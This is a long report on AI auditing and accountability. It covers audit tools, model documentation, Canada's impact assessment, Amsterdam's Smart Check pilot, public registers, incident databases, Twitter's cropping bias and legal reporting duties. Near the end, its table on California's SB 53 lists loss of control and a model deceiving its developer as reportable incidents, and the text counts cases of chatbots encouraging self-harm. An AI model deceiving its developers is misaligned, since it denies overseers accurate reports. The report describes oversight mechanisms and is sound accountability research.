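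Auditors had several reasons for building their own tools. An internal auditor, one of the 35 practitioners Ojewale and colleagues interviewed, needed to process data on millions of users every day, which open-source tools could not do. The same auditor also saw a political advantage in the team having built the infrastructure for testing the organisation's algorithms, because nobody could ignore the team's verdict and ask someone else. An auditor at a civil-society group had the more basic problem that lawmakers were putting the word "audit" into policies when it was unclear what auditors were supposed to check for.

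Access to data came up more often than almost anything else. Auditors had relied on interfaces to platforms such as Reddit and Twitter, but then the companies began charging heavily for them. Some companies make auditors explain their purpose before granting access, which gives the company a chance to prepare. One auditor said that those who get access are usually "willing to say nice things" about the technology. Auditors can instead collect data from outside with scrapers, but these break constantly. A journalist who works this way still preferred it, arguing that access on the company's terms "can actually be a trap" and that a system's outputs are what affect people's lives.

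Once auditors have the data, they still have to make sense of it. A government auditor estimated that 90 per cent of the work was finding out what the tables and columns meant and whether it made sense to combine them. Ojewale and colleagues found no tools for managing or cleaning data in an AI audit, so there is a large gap even in the middle of the process, where tools are otherwise plentiful.

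Collecting data from outside also carries legal risk. In the United States, auditors worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that prosecutors might apply to someone who breaks a website's terms of service. A federal court held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that research into algorithmic discrimination did not violate the act, but a journalist told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that courts were divided and that the law "constantly hangs as a specter" over such work. Companies can also retaliate without going to court. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising through Ad Observer, a tool that let users donate data. The company suggested that a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission required this, but backed away from that claim after the commission called it inaccurate.

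Legal risk also keeps companies from ordering audits. The auditors in the 2022 survey ranked companies' unwillingness to be audited and the cost of an audit as their two biggest barriers. Several interviewees said that company lawyers would rather not know about discrimination, because a company that finds a problem then has to fix it or answer for leaving it unfixed. A legal duty to audit would stop companies from choosing not to look, which may be why respondents ranked such a duty first among 13 possible reforms.

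Maintainers of audit tools want long-term funding because a tool that nobody updates can keep producing results after they are no longer correct. One interviewee suggested expiry dates. Another thought funders would pay if toolmakers could show that a model's faults cost the business money, but found this hard to show for something as "nebulous" as fairness.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked auditors which needs went unmet, and the 43 who answered complained most often about what happens after the audit. Twenty-eight could not get the audited organisation to commit to fixing problems within a set time, and 23 had no power to require changes before launch. Four auditors in five had recommended changes that the organisation never made. The sample is small, self-selected and nearly all from North America and Europe, but the results are consistent with the tool counts.

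### Why builders concentrate on testing

Financial incentives explain part of the pattern. A company that sells a model has good reason to pay for software that finds faults before its customers do, but no obvious reason to pay for software that helps those customers organise against it. Ojewale and colleagues list the 20 best-funded private organisations that make audit tools, and 14 of them make tools for performance analysis. Only one, the legal database company LexisNexis, is listed under advocacy, and none is listed under communication. The funding totals are a poor measure of investment in audit tools because they include money raised for other purposes, such as the 11 billion dollars raised by OpenAI, which heads the list. The share of each type of tool that for-profit companies built is more informative. They made 75 per cent of the tools auditors use to examine a system on the operator's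 terms, but only 19 per cent of the tools auditors use to collect data for themselves.

A second reason is that some tasks are easy to turn into code. CDT (2025), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, arranges assessments by scope, from broad exploration of possible harms to narrow, specific questions. Software is best at the narrow end. A typical example, added to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* in November 2026, is a beginner's program for finding bias. The user uploads a table and picks one column for a sensitive attribute and another for an outcome. The program calculates how often each group gets the good outcome, then subtracts one rate from the other to get the demographic parity difference.

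The city's fraud model shows what these tools can and cannot do. Suppose the audit office uploads a list of all 40,000 claimants, with one column showing who is paid hourly and another showing who was not wrongly flagged. Of the 10,000 hourly workers, 800 were wrongly flagged, so 92 per cent were not. Of the other 30,000 claimants, 600 were wrongly flagged, so 98 per cent were not. Within seconds, the program reports a difference of six percentage points. This is a real finding, but someone first had to suspect that hourly pay mattered and include it in the data. The data also don't show that suspensions lasted nine weeks, and the program can't make the city shorten them.

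Code is also easier to find and count than something like a town's complaints procedure, which has no GitHub page even if it works well. The OECD sorts its catalogue into technical, procedural and educational tools, and most of the technical ones are GitHub projects among the top one per cent by popularity.

Coding cannot explain why standards tools are the largest category, however, since only 8 per cent of them contain any code or data. Nobody needs permission to write a statement of principles or a fairness package, or to test a model they have built or downloaded. But every stage after the audit depends on getting other people to act, and they are usually reluctant.

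Some accountability tools depend on legal rights. MuckRock, one of the data collection tools in the survey, helps people request government records, and it works because a law obliges agencies to respond. Legal databases such as Westlaw help people look for precedents, which are useful only to someone with a right to sue. Programmers can improve these tools, but only a legislature can create the rights behind them, so the tools can do little where those rights don't exist.

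A final reason is that several companies often build one system together. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes how different actors, connected by flows of data, jointly produce what a system does. The city's fraud model might combine a general-purpose model from one company, a scoring product that a second company built on it, and income estimates from a third. Each company can test its own part and find it satisfactory. But hourly workers were harmed because the model treated irregular incomes as a sign of fraud and the office had too few staff to check its flags, and no supplier could address both problems.

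A supply chain like this favours testing over remedy. A company can limit a test to its own product, but compensation requires a decision about who pays. Costanza-Chock and colleagues report that vendors tend to blame clients for misusing products, while clients tend to blame vendors for selling flawed ones. In their survey, 86 per cent held that both are responsible when a third party's tool or data is biased. That principle is sensible, but it does not settle which company should compensate a claimant. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend a responsibility matrix, a chart that assigns each task to a named role. This could work within one organisation, but separate companies would have to write the same assignments into their contracts, to which the claimant is not a party.

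### Whether the last stages need tools

A sceptic could say that counting tools misses the point, because the last stages of a pipeline depend on institutions. A court can order a city to repay its claimants without special software, and an auditor can publish a report with a word processor. Two tools for communicating results may be enough, and the absence of a remedy category may reflect how people use the word "tool" more than the state of remedy itself.

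Much of the evidence supports the sceptic. The three most common unmet needs in the 2022 survey were a commitment to fix problems, the power to require changes to a system and the power to change how engineers build one, none of which a tool can supply. The auditors whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed also named obstacles to impact unrelated to tools, above all a lack of funding. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (2025) extends the institutional argument to an earlier stage of the process, holding that external audits need credible standards and that standards from the industry itself lack credibility. This suggests that even the category with the most tools in the tool survey still lacks credible standards.

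But institutions need tools too. When the regulator orders the city to clear the 1,400 honest claimants, someone has to find them in the logs, match them to current addresses and work out what each one lost. The advice centre that noticed thirty stopped payments would have had a stronger complaint if it could have shown the same thing happening in other cities. Ojewale and colleagues found no registry of audit reports, so a regulator would have had no obvious place to check whether anyone had already examined the same product. They did find the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, where advocates fighting algorithmic cuts to public benefits share resources. It has no legal power, but an advocate in one state can use it to build on work done in others.

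The sceptic is therefore right that legal powers should come before tools. A program that calculates compensation is worth writing once somebody has a duty to pay. Tools for the last stages are scarce mostly because those powers are missing, and funding a hundred more would probably not change much for claimants in a city that no regulator has authority over.

### One project or several bodies

Kuehnert and colleagues want organisations to take a single end-to-end approach, because faults can arise between the phases that separate tools cover. Their example is AI Fairness 360, an IBM package that addresses fairness in data processing, modelling and testing. A model can pass all its tests and still lead to unfair decisions, because people respond differently to the same output. In one study of a child abuse hotline, senior staff were more likely than others to refer a case for investigation.

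Dividing the work protects independence, because a body that wrote the impact assessment, audited the system and then decided on the penalty would be judging its own work. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) classifies hundreds of assessment methods by scope and independence, and argues that no single method is enough because each involves a tradeoff between access and credibility. The 2022 survey found a similar tradeoff. Among hired contractors, 58 per cent lacked access to data or technical details, as did half of the outsiders but none of the company's own employees. However, half of the outsiders could always disclose their results, while about 30 per cent of the employees and contractors could do so at most half of the time. These percentages are rough because the survey covered only 12 employees, 16 contractors and 11 outsiders, but the pattern is what one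 would expect.

Auditors inside a company face a smaller version of the same choice. One head of internal audit told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the risk and compliance department was the safest place for the audit team but also the worst, because engineers hate getting emails from lawyers.

Both arguments can be right, because one project can design a pipeline without operating all of it. The design must specify which logs the developer keeps, what an audit report must contain, which regulator receives it and who then has to look for the people affected. Different bodies can do the work at each stage and stay independent, provided that each produces what the next one needs. Dividing the work without such a design is risky, because a stage can be done well and still leave the next without the information it needs. If the city's auditors reported only the six-point difference between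 hourly workers and everyone else, they would have done a competent fairness test, but the regulator would have no names, dates or losses to work out whom the city owes and how much.

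## Design, documentation and assessment before release

A regulator can get names, dates and losses from the city only if someone decided before launch to record them. Such decisions belong to the first stage of the pipeline. Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed a method for this stage in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). The method is an internal audit of a product still in development.

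### The five steps of SMACTR

The SMACTR method is named after its five steps: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Raji and colleagues illustrate them with an invented consulting firm that has two clients, one who wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile and one who wants a child abuse screening tool.

In scoping, the auditors establish what the product is for and which principles the company has promised to follow. They look at similar products elsewhere but do little work on the system itself. They then write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, which describes how the system might change people's lives and how severe the harm could be. The photo booth seems harmless at this point, since the worst outcome is an annoyed customer, but a faulty screening tool could separate a family or leave a child in danger.

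During mapping, the auditors find out who built each part of the system and interview them, because engineers' decisions can be sensible individually but cause problems in combination. The auditors also start listing ways the system could fail. Even the seemingly harmless photo booth may ignore autistic people and people from cultures with different norms about smiling.

During artifact collection, the auditors mostly check that the paperwork exists. If a document is missing, they may write it themselves or require the product team to write it. In testing, the auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the failures they consider most important. They rate each risk high, medium or low by combining its likelihood, estimated from the tests, with its severity, estimated in the earlier steps.

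In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree with the engineers on a plan to reduce the risks. The photo booth can go ahead after retraining on more varied faces, with the smile trigger off by default. The firm may have to postpone or cancel the screening tool. All the documents go into a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, so that someone can later reconstruct the key decisions.

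| Step | What the product team supplies | What the auditors produce |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Requirements document, statement of principles | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Interviews, records of earlier versions | Map of the people involved, interview findings, first list of failures |
| Artifact collection | Model cards, datasheets | Checklist of documents |
| Testing | The system itself | Test results, risk chart |
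| Reflection | A mitigation plan, written jointly with the auditors | Summary report |

Raji and colleagues explain who writes most of these documents but not who signs them. One workable rule is that the head of the product team signs what the team supplies, the head of audit signs the findings, and one named executive signs the decision to launch. The executive's signature matters most because *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* lets auditors present their findings but gives them no veto over the company leaders' decision. The paper's two cases are hypothetical, so they show how the method works but not whether it changes real products.

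### A failure-mode table for the benefits model

The failure list begun during mapping is a failure modes and effects analysis, a standard tool in aerospace and medical device engineering. Its users ask how each part of a design could fail and what would happen if it did. In 2020, Raji and colleagues knew of nobody who had applied it to ethical risks in AI products.

The benefits office could have filled in such a table before launching its fraud model. Suppose it expected 2,000 flags a year and its investigators could check 1,500. It would score each possible failure's severity and likelihood from 1 to 5, multiply the two scores, and decide in advance not to launch while any failure scored 15 or more.

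| Failure | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model mistakes irregular pay for hidden earnings | Honest hourly workers lose payments | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Flags arrive faster than investigators can check them | Suspensions last for months and some claimants fall behind on rent | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Letters do not mention the model | Claimants cannot challenge the flag | 3 | 5 | 15 |
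| Income records are out of date | Claimants have to send payslips again | 2 | 3 | 6 |

A backlog merits the 5 for likelihood because the queue grows by 500 claims over the year, which is four months' work. The wait for a check rises from zero for claims flagged on the first day to about 17 weeks for those flagged on the last, so the average is nearly nine weeks. Waits pass the promised two weeks only six weeks after launch.

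Three failures block the launch. Retraining the model might lower the likelihood of the first from 4 to 3, but the backlog would remain. A better solution is to keep paying every claimant until an investigator has checked the flag. A wrong flag or a long wait then does much less damage, so the severity of the first two failures falls to 2 and their scores to 8 and 10. New letters that mention the model reduce the likelihood of the third failure to 1 and its score to 3. The decision changes from "launch as planned" to "launch once payments continue during checks and the letters are ready". For some weeks longer, the city pays the 600 or so claims that really are out of order, but it can estimate and defend that cost.

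A well-known weakness of the method is that it can rank rare but severe failures below frequent minor ones. An eviction with severity 5 and likelihood 1 scores only 5, less than the nuisance of sending payslips twice. The office could require a fix for every failure of severity 5, however unlikely. The cut-off of 15 is also a judgement. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how close to equal a model's performance across groups has to be, but leave the question open. Choosing the cut-off before scoring at least stops the office from adjusting it to suit the launch date.

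### Model cards, datasheets and what they leave out

A model card should describe a model's purpose and limits, how the developer built it, and how well it works for different groups of people. A good card for the fraud model would give the rate of false flags separately for hourly and salaried workers, and would warn against stopping payments on a flag alone. A datasheet describes a dataset, including how its makers collected the data and whether the data are about people. It can reveal a gap in the data before anyone trains a model. In the photo booth example, the datasheet shows that the face dataset is fairly balanced between men and women but that 78 per cent of the people in it are 45 or younger.

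Many developers write neither document. In October 2022, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted 74,970 models, and Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, found cards for 32,111 of them. These models accounted for about 90 per cent of downloads, so most users had something to read. What they could read was mostly about training:

| Section of the card | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
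|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2% | 9% |

Liang and colleagues identified the sections by keyword, so they may have missed some limitations described under other headings. But only 8 per cent of the sections they found on uses discussed misuse. Software had written 85 per cent of the environmental sections. It can easily record facts such as energy use, but a person still has to consider who might misuse a model.

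Datasets had even less documentation. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that in July 2022, 40 per cent of models and 28 per cent of datasets on the same site had a card that was not empty.

Smaller studies also find more technical detail than warnings. In *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), only 32 per cent of the documents examined described when not to use the model. The *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers 100 cards from Hugging Face. Over 90 per cent of them included evaluation metrics, about 60 per cent listed out-of-scope uses and about 20 per cent dealt with interpretability. The evaluation figure is hardly comparable with the 15 per cent from 2022, which came from a count of every card on the site.

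A filled-in section may still be useless. The 2022 study found that many cards from companies and GitHub projects mentioned ethical considerations but gave too little information to examine an actual problem. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) points out that three earlier analyses of model cards never compared the cards' contents with AI ethics guidelines.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether model cards affect downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Over the next three weeks, downloads of these models rose moderately compared with 92 similar models that received no new card. The increase gives developers a reason to write cards, but download counts don't show whether any reader noticed a flaw or decided against an unsuitable model.

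*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the largest developers had also become less open. It scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. That year IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and with what effects. They published many test results, but none adequately disclosed how far the test material overlapped with the training data, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

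Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues replaced many of the indicators in 2025 and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Six companies also submitted no report, so the researchers gathered the information themselves, and companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was among the top three.

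### Canada's mandatory questionnaire

An impact assessment covers the whole use of a system, so it should include details that a model card would normally omit, such as the number of investigators in a benefits office. Canada requires an impact assessment from federal departments that fully or partly automate administrative decisions. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that users include the employment and transport agencies, the veterans' department and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

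The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online form with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers can add up to 169 points and the mitigation answers to 77. Nearly two-thirds of the risk points are for the data a system uses and its impact on people. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15 per cent from the risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels the system is assigned.

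Suppose a federal version of the fraud model scores 92 risk points, or 54 per cent, which puts it at Level III. With 62 mitigation points, just over the threshold, its score drops to 78, or 46 per cent, and it moves to Level II. With 61 points it stays at Level III. In the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the levels carried these duties, among others:

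| Level | Score | Expert review | Notice to the public | Final decision | Approval to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | None | The system may decide | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | The system may decide | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | Notice and a published description | A human | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | Notice and a published description | A human | Treasury Board |

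Under these rules, a single mitigation point could remove the requirements for a human decision and for approval by the head of the department. The government amended the directive in June 2025. A November 2024 draft, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would have required a senior official to approve systems at Levels I and II. It would also have made departments record complaints and cases in which staff overrule the system, and later stages of the pipeline could have used those records. The draft dropped the directive's section on the consequences of non-compliance.

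Two details of the scoring are hard to defend. A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so ignorance about a risk makes the system look safer. Consultation also accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could earn the full deduction without earning any points for consultation. The expert review from Level II upwards gives some protection against a flattering self-assessment, especially if the expert also checks the form, as the 2024 draft proposed.

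According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the requirement covers about 97 federal institutions. It excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, as well as systems that predate April 2020 unless a department has significantly modified them. It would not apply to a city's fraud model.

It is harder to tell how completely the covered departments file, because that requires comparing the number of published assessments with the number of systems that need one. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes a federal register of AI systems that could eventually supply the second number. For its first version, officials drew on impact assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. The impact assessments evidently didn't cover all government AI systems, although many of the others may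 not have needed one.

### Amsterdam's careful attempt

Amsterdam built almost the same kind of system as the imaginary city, but took much more care. Biased algorithms had already led the Dutch authorities to pursue innocent people for benefit fraud. The city wanted a fair model that would protect vulnerable people as well as make the welfare system more efficient, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's account of reporting by the newspaper Trouw.

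The model, called Smart Check, used 15 data points to select social assistance applications for investigation. An employee then checked the result, according to the City of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register. According to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), a citizen council on work and income advised on the model's design and use. When tests revealed bias, the city revised the model, then piloted it on real applications for several months from April 2023.

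Accounts of the pilot differ. A project summary on Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw reports that some biases remained, including one against women, and that this led the city to scrap the system. It also says the city found the model neither fair nor effective. The accounts of bias are compatible, since a model can make fewer mistakes overall while making more of them about women. The two summaries do conflict on effectiveness, and the city's decision to give up a model it had worked on for years fits the less favourable account better.

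Small pilots often give inconclusive results. Suppose a pilot covers 500 honest women and 500 honest men and wrongly flags 60 of the women and 45 of the men. The rates are 12 and 9 per cent, but the margin of error on the gap is nearly four points either way, so the true gap could be zero or almost seven points. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gap of three points, the pilot would need about 1,600 honest applicants of each sex. A city can do this calculation before the pilot and extend the pilot if the numbers are too small.

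The early work kept Amsterdam from putting a biased model into general use. But a fix in testing can guarantee little, because bias reappeared when the city piloted the revised model on real applicants. Those applicants bore some of the risk, which is why Canada's directive treats a pilot that affects real people as a system in use. Dropping the model also had a drawback if the city's summary is right about false positives, because the old method wrongly sends more people to investigators than Smart Check did.

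### Who can stop a launch

Amsterdam's city government was willing to abandon its own project. Elsewhere, the assessment often comes too late to matter, after managers have signed a contract and announced the savings. Canada has tried to prevent this by having departments fill in the form when design begins and again before launch, to check that it still matches what they built. In its 2022 review of the directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that departments also publish the assessment and complete the expert review before a system goes into use, and the 2023 text includes both rules.

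An early assessment still achieves little if nobody who reads it has the power to change or stop a launch, as many auditors complained in the 2022 survey. If a committee or executive has that power, the design history file should record each time they use it. When a company has assessed 50 products without changing or delaying any of them, either the products were unusually good or the assessments had no effect.

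Assessors also tend to find only the harms they set out to look for. SMACTR measures a product against the company's own principles, so a company whose principles do not mention delay might test the fraud model thoroughly without checking how long suspensions last. This is why Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review. An advice centre, for example, could have told the benefits office how losing housing benefit for nine weeks affects a tenant.

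Raji and colleagues make a good case for internal audits despite all three problems. External auditors usually arrive after a system has already hurt people, and they often see only its outputs. Internal auditors can examine training data and unfinished versions, question the engineers and recommend that the company abandon the product. Their records can also help outsiders later. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests and warn that audits could become mere reputation management.

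The gap in access depends partly on the contract, however. When a Canadian department buys proprietary software for automated decisions, the 2023 directive requires it to keep the right to test the software and have outside parties audit it. If the city puts the same clause in its contract before launch, an outside auditor can later examine both the fraud model and the decisions it led to.

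## Finding harms once a system is in use

A contract that lets an outsider examine the fraud model is of little use until somebody suspects that the model is causing harm. That suspicion can come from four channels: public registers of systems, databases of AI incidents, reports from users and workers, and incident reports that the law requires companies to file with an authority.

### Registers of systems in use

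Since 2020, New York City has had to publish a yearly list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use, according to Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026). An agency must report a tool if it uses machine learning or a similar method, helps make decisions, and materially affects the public's rights, safety or access to services. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) shows that 19 of the 58 participating agencies reported 86 tools for 2025, up from 55 tools the year before and 31 in 2022. The other 39 agencies, including the Department of Buildings and the Housing Authority, reported none.

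Some of those zeros are surely correct, but nobody outside the agencies checks them thoroughly. At a council hearing in October 2024, transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024), city official Alex Foard said it was "up to the agency to identify the tools". His office asks agencies to certify their answers and often discusses the submissions with them. The increase from 55 tools to 86 could therefore mean that agencies are using more algorithms, reporting more of them, or both.

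The list is also slow to add new tools. In February 2025 the city's child welfare agency began scoring families on the risk of a future finding of abuse or neglect, but the earliest the public list could include that model was thirteen months later. The entries describe tools but not how well they work. One covers an older model that helps the same agency choose about 3,000 of 50,000 investigations for extra review. It gives the size of the training data (815,284 observations) but no error rate. An auditor could use the list to choose a tool to examine, but would have to learn elsewhere whether the tool had hurt anyone.

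New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli audited New York City's AI governance in 2023 and published a follow-up on 27 August 2026. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had only "partially implemented" all three of his recommendations. DiNapoli told City & State, in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026), that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal process for public concerns about them. A resident who suspects that the city is using a tool may therefore be unable to confirm it. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, is supposed to take complaints, but by late summer the city had announced little beyond a budget for six posts.

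The state's first inventory has larger gaps. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) found that 13 of roughly 100 state agencies had listed a total of 19 programs. The Department of Motor Vehicles listed two, but not the facial recognition software it has used against fraud since 2010. Agencies can ask to withhold a tool for privacy or safety reasons, so a reader can't tell whether a missing system was withheld or forgotten.

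The United Kingdom has better data on compliance. Its register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, dates from 2021 and held only seven records in March 2024. According to Computer Weekly, the National Audit Office found that month that eight of 32 public bodies considered themselves "always or usually compliant". The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs much of the benefits system, had never submitted a record, according to Public Law Project's *ATRS joint letter* (2024). The register had 33 records when a parliamentary committee criticised it in March 2025, according to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports 125 records by April 2026.

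A funding condition probably explains part of that growth. In an answer to parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the minister Ian Murray said that a team requesting funds for a tool within the standard's scope must first commit to publishing a record. This condition gives the standard some force without a statute, but it presumably has little effect on tools that need no new money.

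The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March of that year. It calls this "a full picture" of central government, which overstates the coverage. The target left out arm's-length bodies, the semi-independent agencies that deliver many public services, and it measured departments against lists they had drawn up themselves. Murray acknowledged two months later that no single mechanism counts every tool in use.

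### Incident databases and the press

A complete register can still contain no harms, whereas incident databases start from the harm. The three main databases collect cases in different ways. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, and its editors group reports about the same event under a single number. For instance, when *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) introduced the database, incident 3 grouped 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. People also select the cases in the AIAAIC Repository, but it includes wider controversies. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) gives job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing as examples. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor clusters news stories from around the world and also covers hazards, where harm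 was possible but had not happened.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) counted 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, after removing duplicates and hazards. Of these, 6,129 came from the OECD monitor and 2,872 from the two curated databases.

Nearly all these cases come from the press. If the fraud model had delayed 1,400 honest people's benefits in a town with no local newspaper, the case would probably appear in none of the three. Even when the media do report incidents, *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) estimates that only a very small fraction reach the AI Incident Database, and almost all of those come from English-language reports. The press also favours sudden, dramatic events, such as car crashes or scandals at famous companies, over harms like late housing payments. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*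 (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that slow, diffuse harms are under-represented as a result. In one count, reported in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), Tesla and Facebook each accounted for about 6 per cent of the AI Incident Database.

Editors also add some inconsistency, because they have to decide what counts as an AI incident and how much harm it did. Even with perfect editing, the totals would not measure how dangerous AI is. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count depends on how readily people report harm and how widely they use the systems, as well as how often each use does harm.

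Their search for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, shows how misleading counts can be. In the AI Incident Database they found two entries for 2024, covering two harms, and twelve for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of the twelve described individual people, three described safety tests, and three were composites. The composites, one of which was based on a statement by OpenAI about its users, probably account for most of the 2025 harms. Counting entries gives a sixfold rise and counting harms gives a rise of at least five-thousandfold, but neither figure shows whether chatbots became more dangerous.

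Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately, then comparing their trends. If complaints about the fraud model doubled from 30 to 60 while the city tripled its flags from 2,000 to 6,000, complaints per flag would have fallen by a third. Under their method, analysts decline to answer when even experts can't narrow an estimate to within a factor of a hundred. The method is sensible, but it depends on knowing how many people a system affects, and that figure is not public for most kinds of AI harm.

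### Users, workers and Twitter's cropped photographs

The people a system affects can notice a fault long before a reporter does. Twitter's photo previews are a well-known example. From 2018, the company cropped them around the spot where a model predicted people would look first. In September 2020, users noticed that when a picture contained a Black face and a white one, the preview often showed the white one. They tested this by posting tall images with a face at each end and swapping the positions. Twitter said it had checked for bias before launch and found none, but agreed to look again.

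Twitter published its results in May 2021. Its researchers had compared pairs of faces and found an 8 per cent departure from equal treatment in favour of women over men, and a 4 per cent departure in favour of white people over Black people. These gaps were smaller than many of the users' examples had suggested, but in the same direction. By then Twitter had begun showing most photographs uncropped in its phone apps, so the person posting chose the framing.

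In the summer of 2021, Twitter released the code for its image-cropping model and held a bias bounty, an idea borrowed from computer security, where companies pay outsiders who find flaws in their software. Twitter ran the contest through HackerOne, an established platform for such schemes, and offered a top prize of $3,500. The winner generated artificial faces and showed that the model scored younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned versions higher. Other entrants found that it tended to crop out people with white hair and favoured Latin script over Arabic. Twitter's own study had concentrated on race and gender, so the outsiders found harms the company had not looked for.

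Of the six stages, users did the harm discovery, a separate research team inside Twitter did something close to an internal audit, and the company handled publication. The assessment before release had evidently been too weak. There was no enforcement, because no regulator or court was involved. The changed feature helped future users. Nobody offered a remedy to the people the model had already cropped out, though it is hard to say what a suitable one would have been. The response depended on the company's goodwill and its fear of bad publicity. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he dismissed nearly all of the research team.

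This case was also unusually easy for users to investigate, because anyone with an account could run the model in seconds, as often as they liked, and publish the results. A benefit claimant sees only the decision on her own claim and can't resubmit it listing a salaried job to see what changes. She may not know that software played a part, which is one reason that laws relying on complaints, such as New York City's law on hiring software, can go almost unused.

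Caseworkers are better placed than claimants to see patterns. A caseworker who handles forty suspended claims a month could notice a pattern among hourly workers sooner than they could, but she would have to criticise her employer to report it. California's law on frontier models protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it doesn't protect staff in a benefits office.

Several of the auditors whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed thought that organisations that want such knowledge should ask for it. Doing so can widen the range of harms to test for, and affected groups may trust the audit more and support what follows from it. But the auditors also warned of "participation washing", in which an organisation takes people's time and experience, or displays their presence, without giving them influence. They wanted fair pay, a role for communities in developing systems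 as well as auditing them, and long-term observation whose findings lead to changes in the system. In the advice centre's case, the city would pay for the hours the centre spends compiling cases and report back on what the city changed.

Bias bounties meet these conditions only partly. A contest pays only the winners, ends after a week or so, and attracts people who can program, who may not be the people the system harms. Ojewale and colleagues list the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, from the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington, among the few tools built for working with affected communities.

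### What companies must report, and to whom

Legal duties to report could reach harms that neither the press nor the public sees. The main ones are narrow:

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Authority | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The developer; a deployer must alert the developer and then the authority | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach |
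| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The developer | Serious incidents | EU AI Office | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm, loss of control or stolen model weights that lead to death or injury, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |

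California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a high threshold for catastrophe: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of damage. New York State's similar RAISE Act applies from 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports or even encouraged voluntary ones. They also consider the EU's definition of a serious incident too narrow because it excludes many harms that an ordinary reader would call serious.

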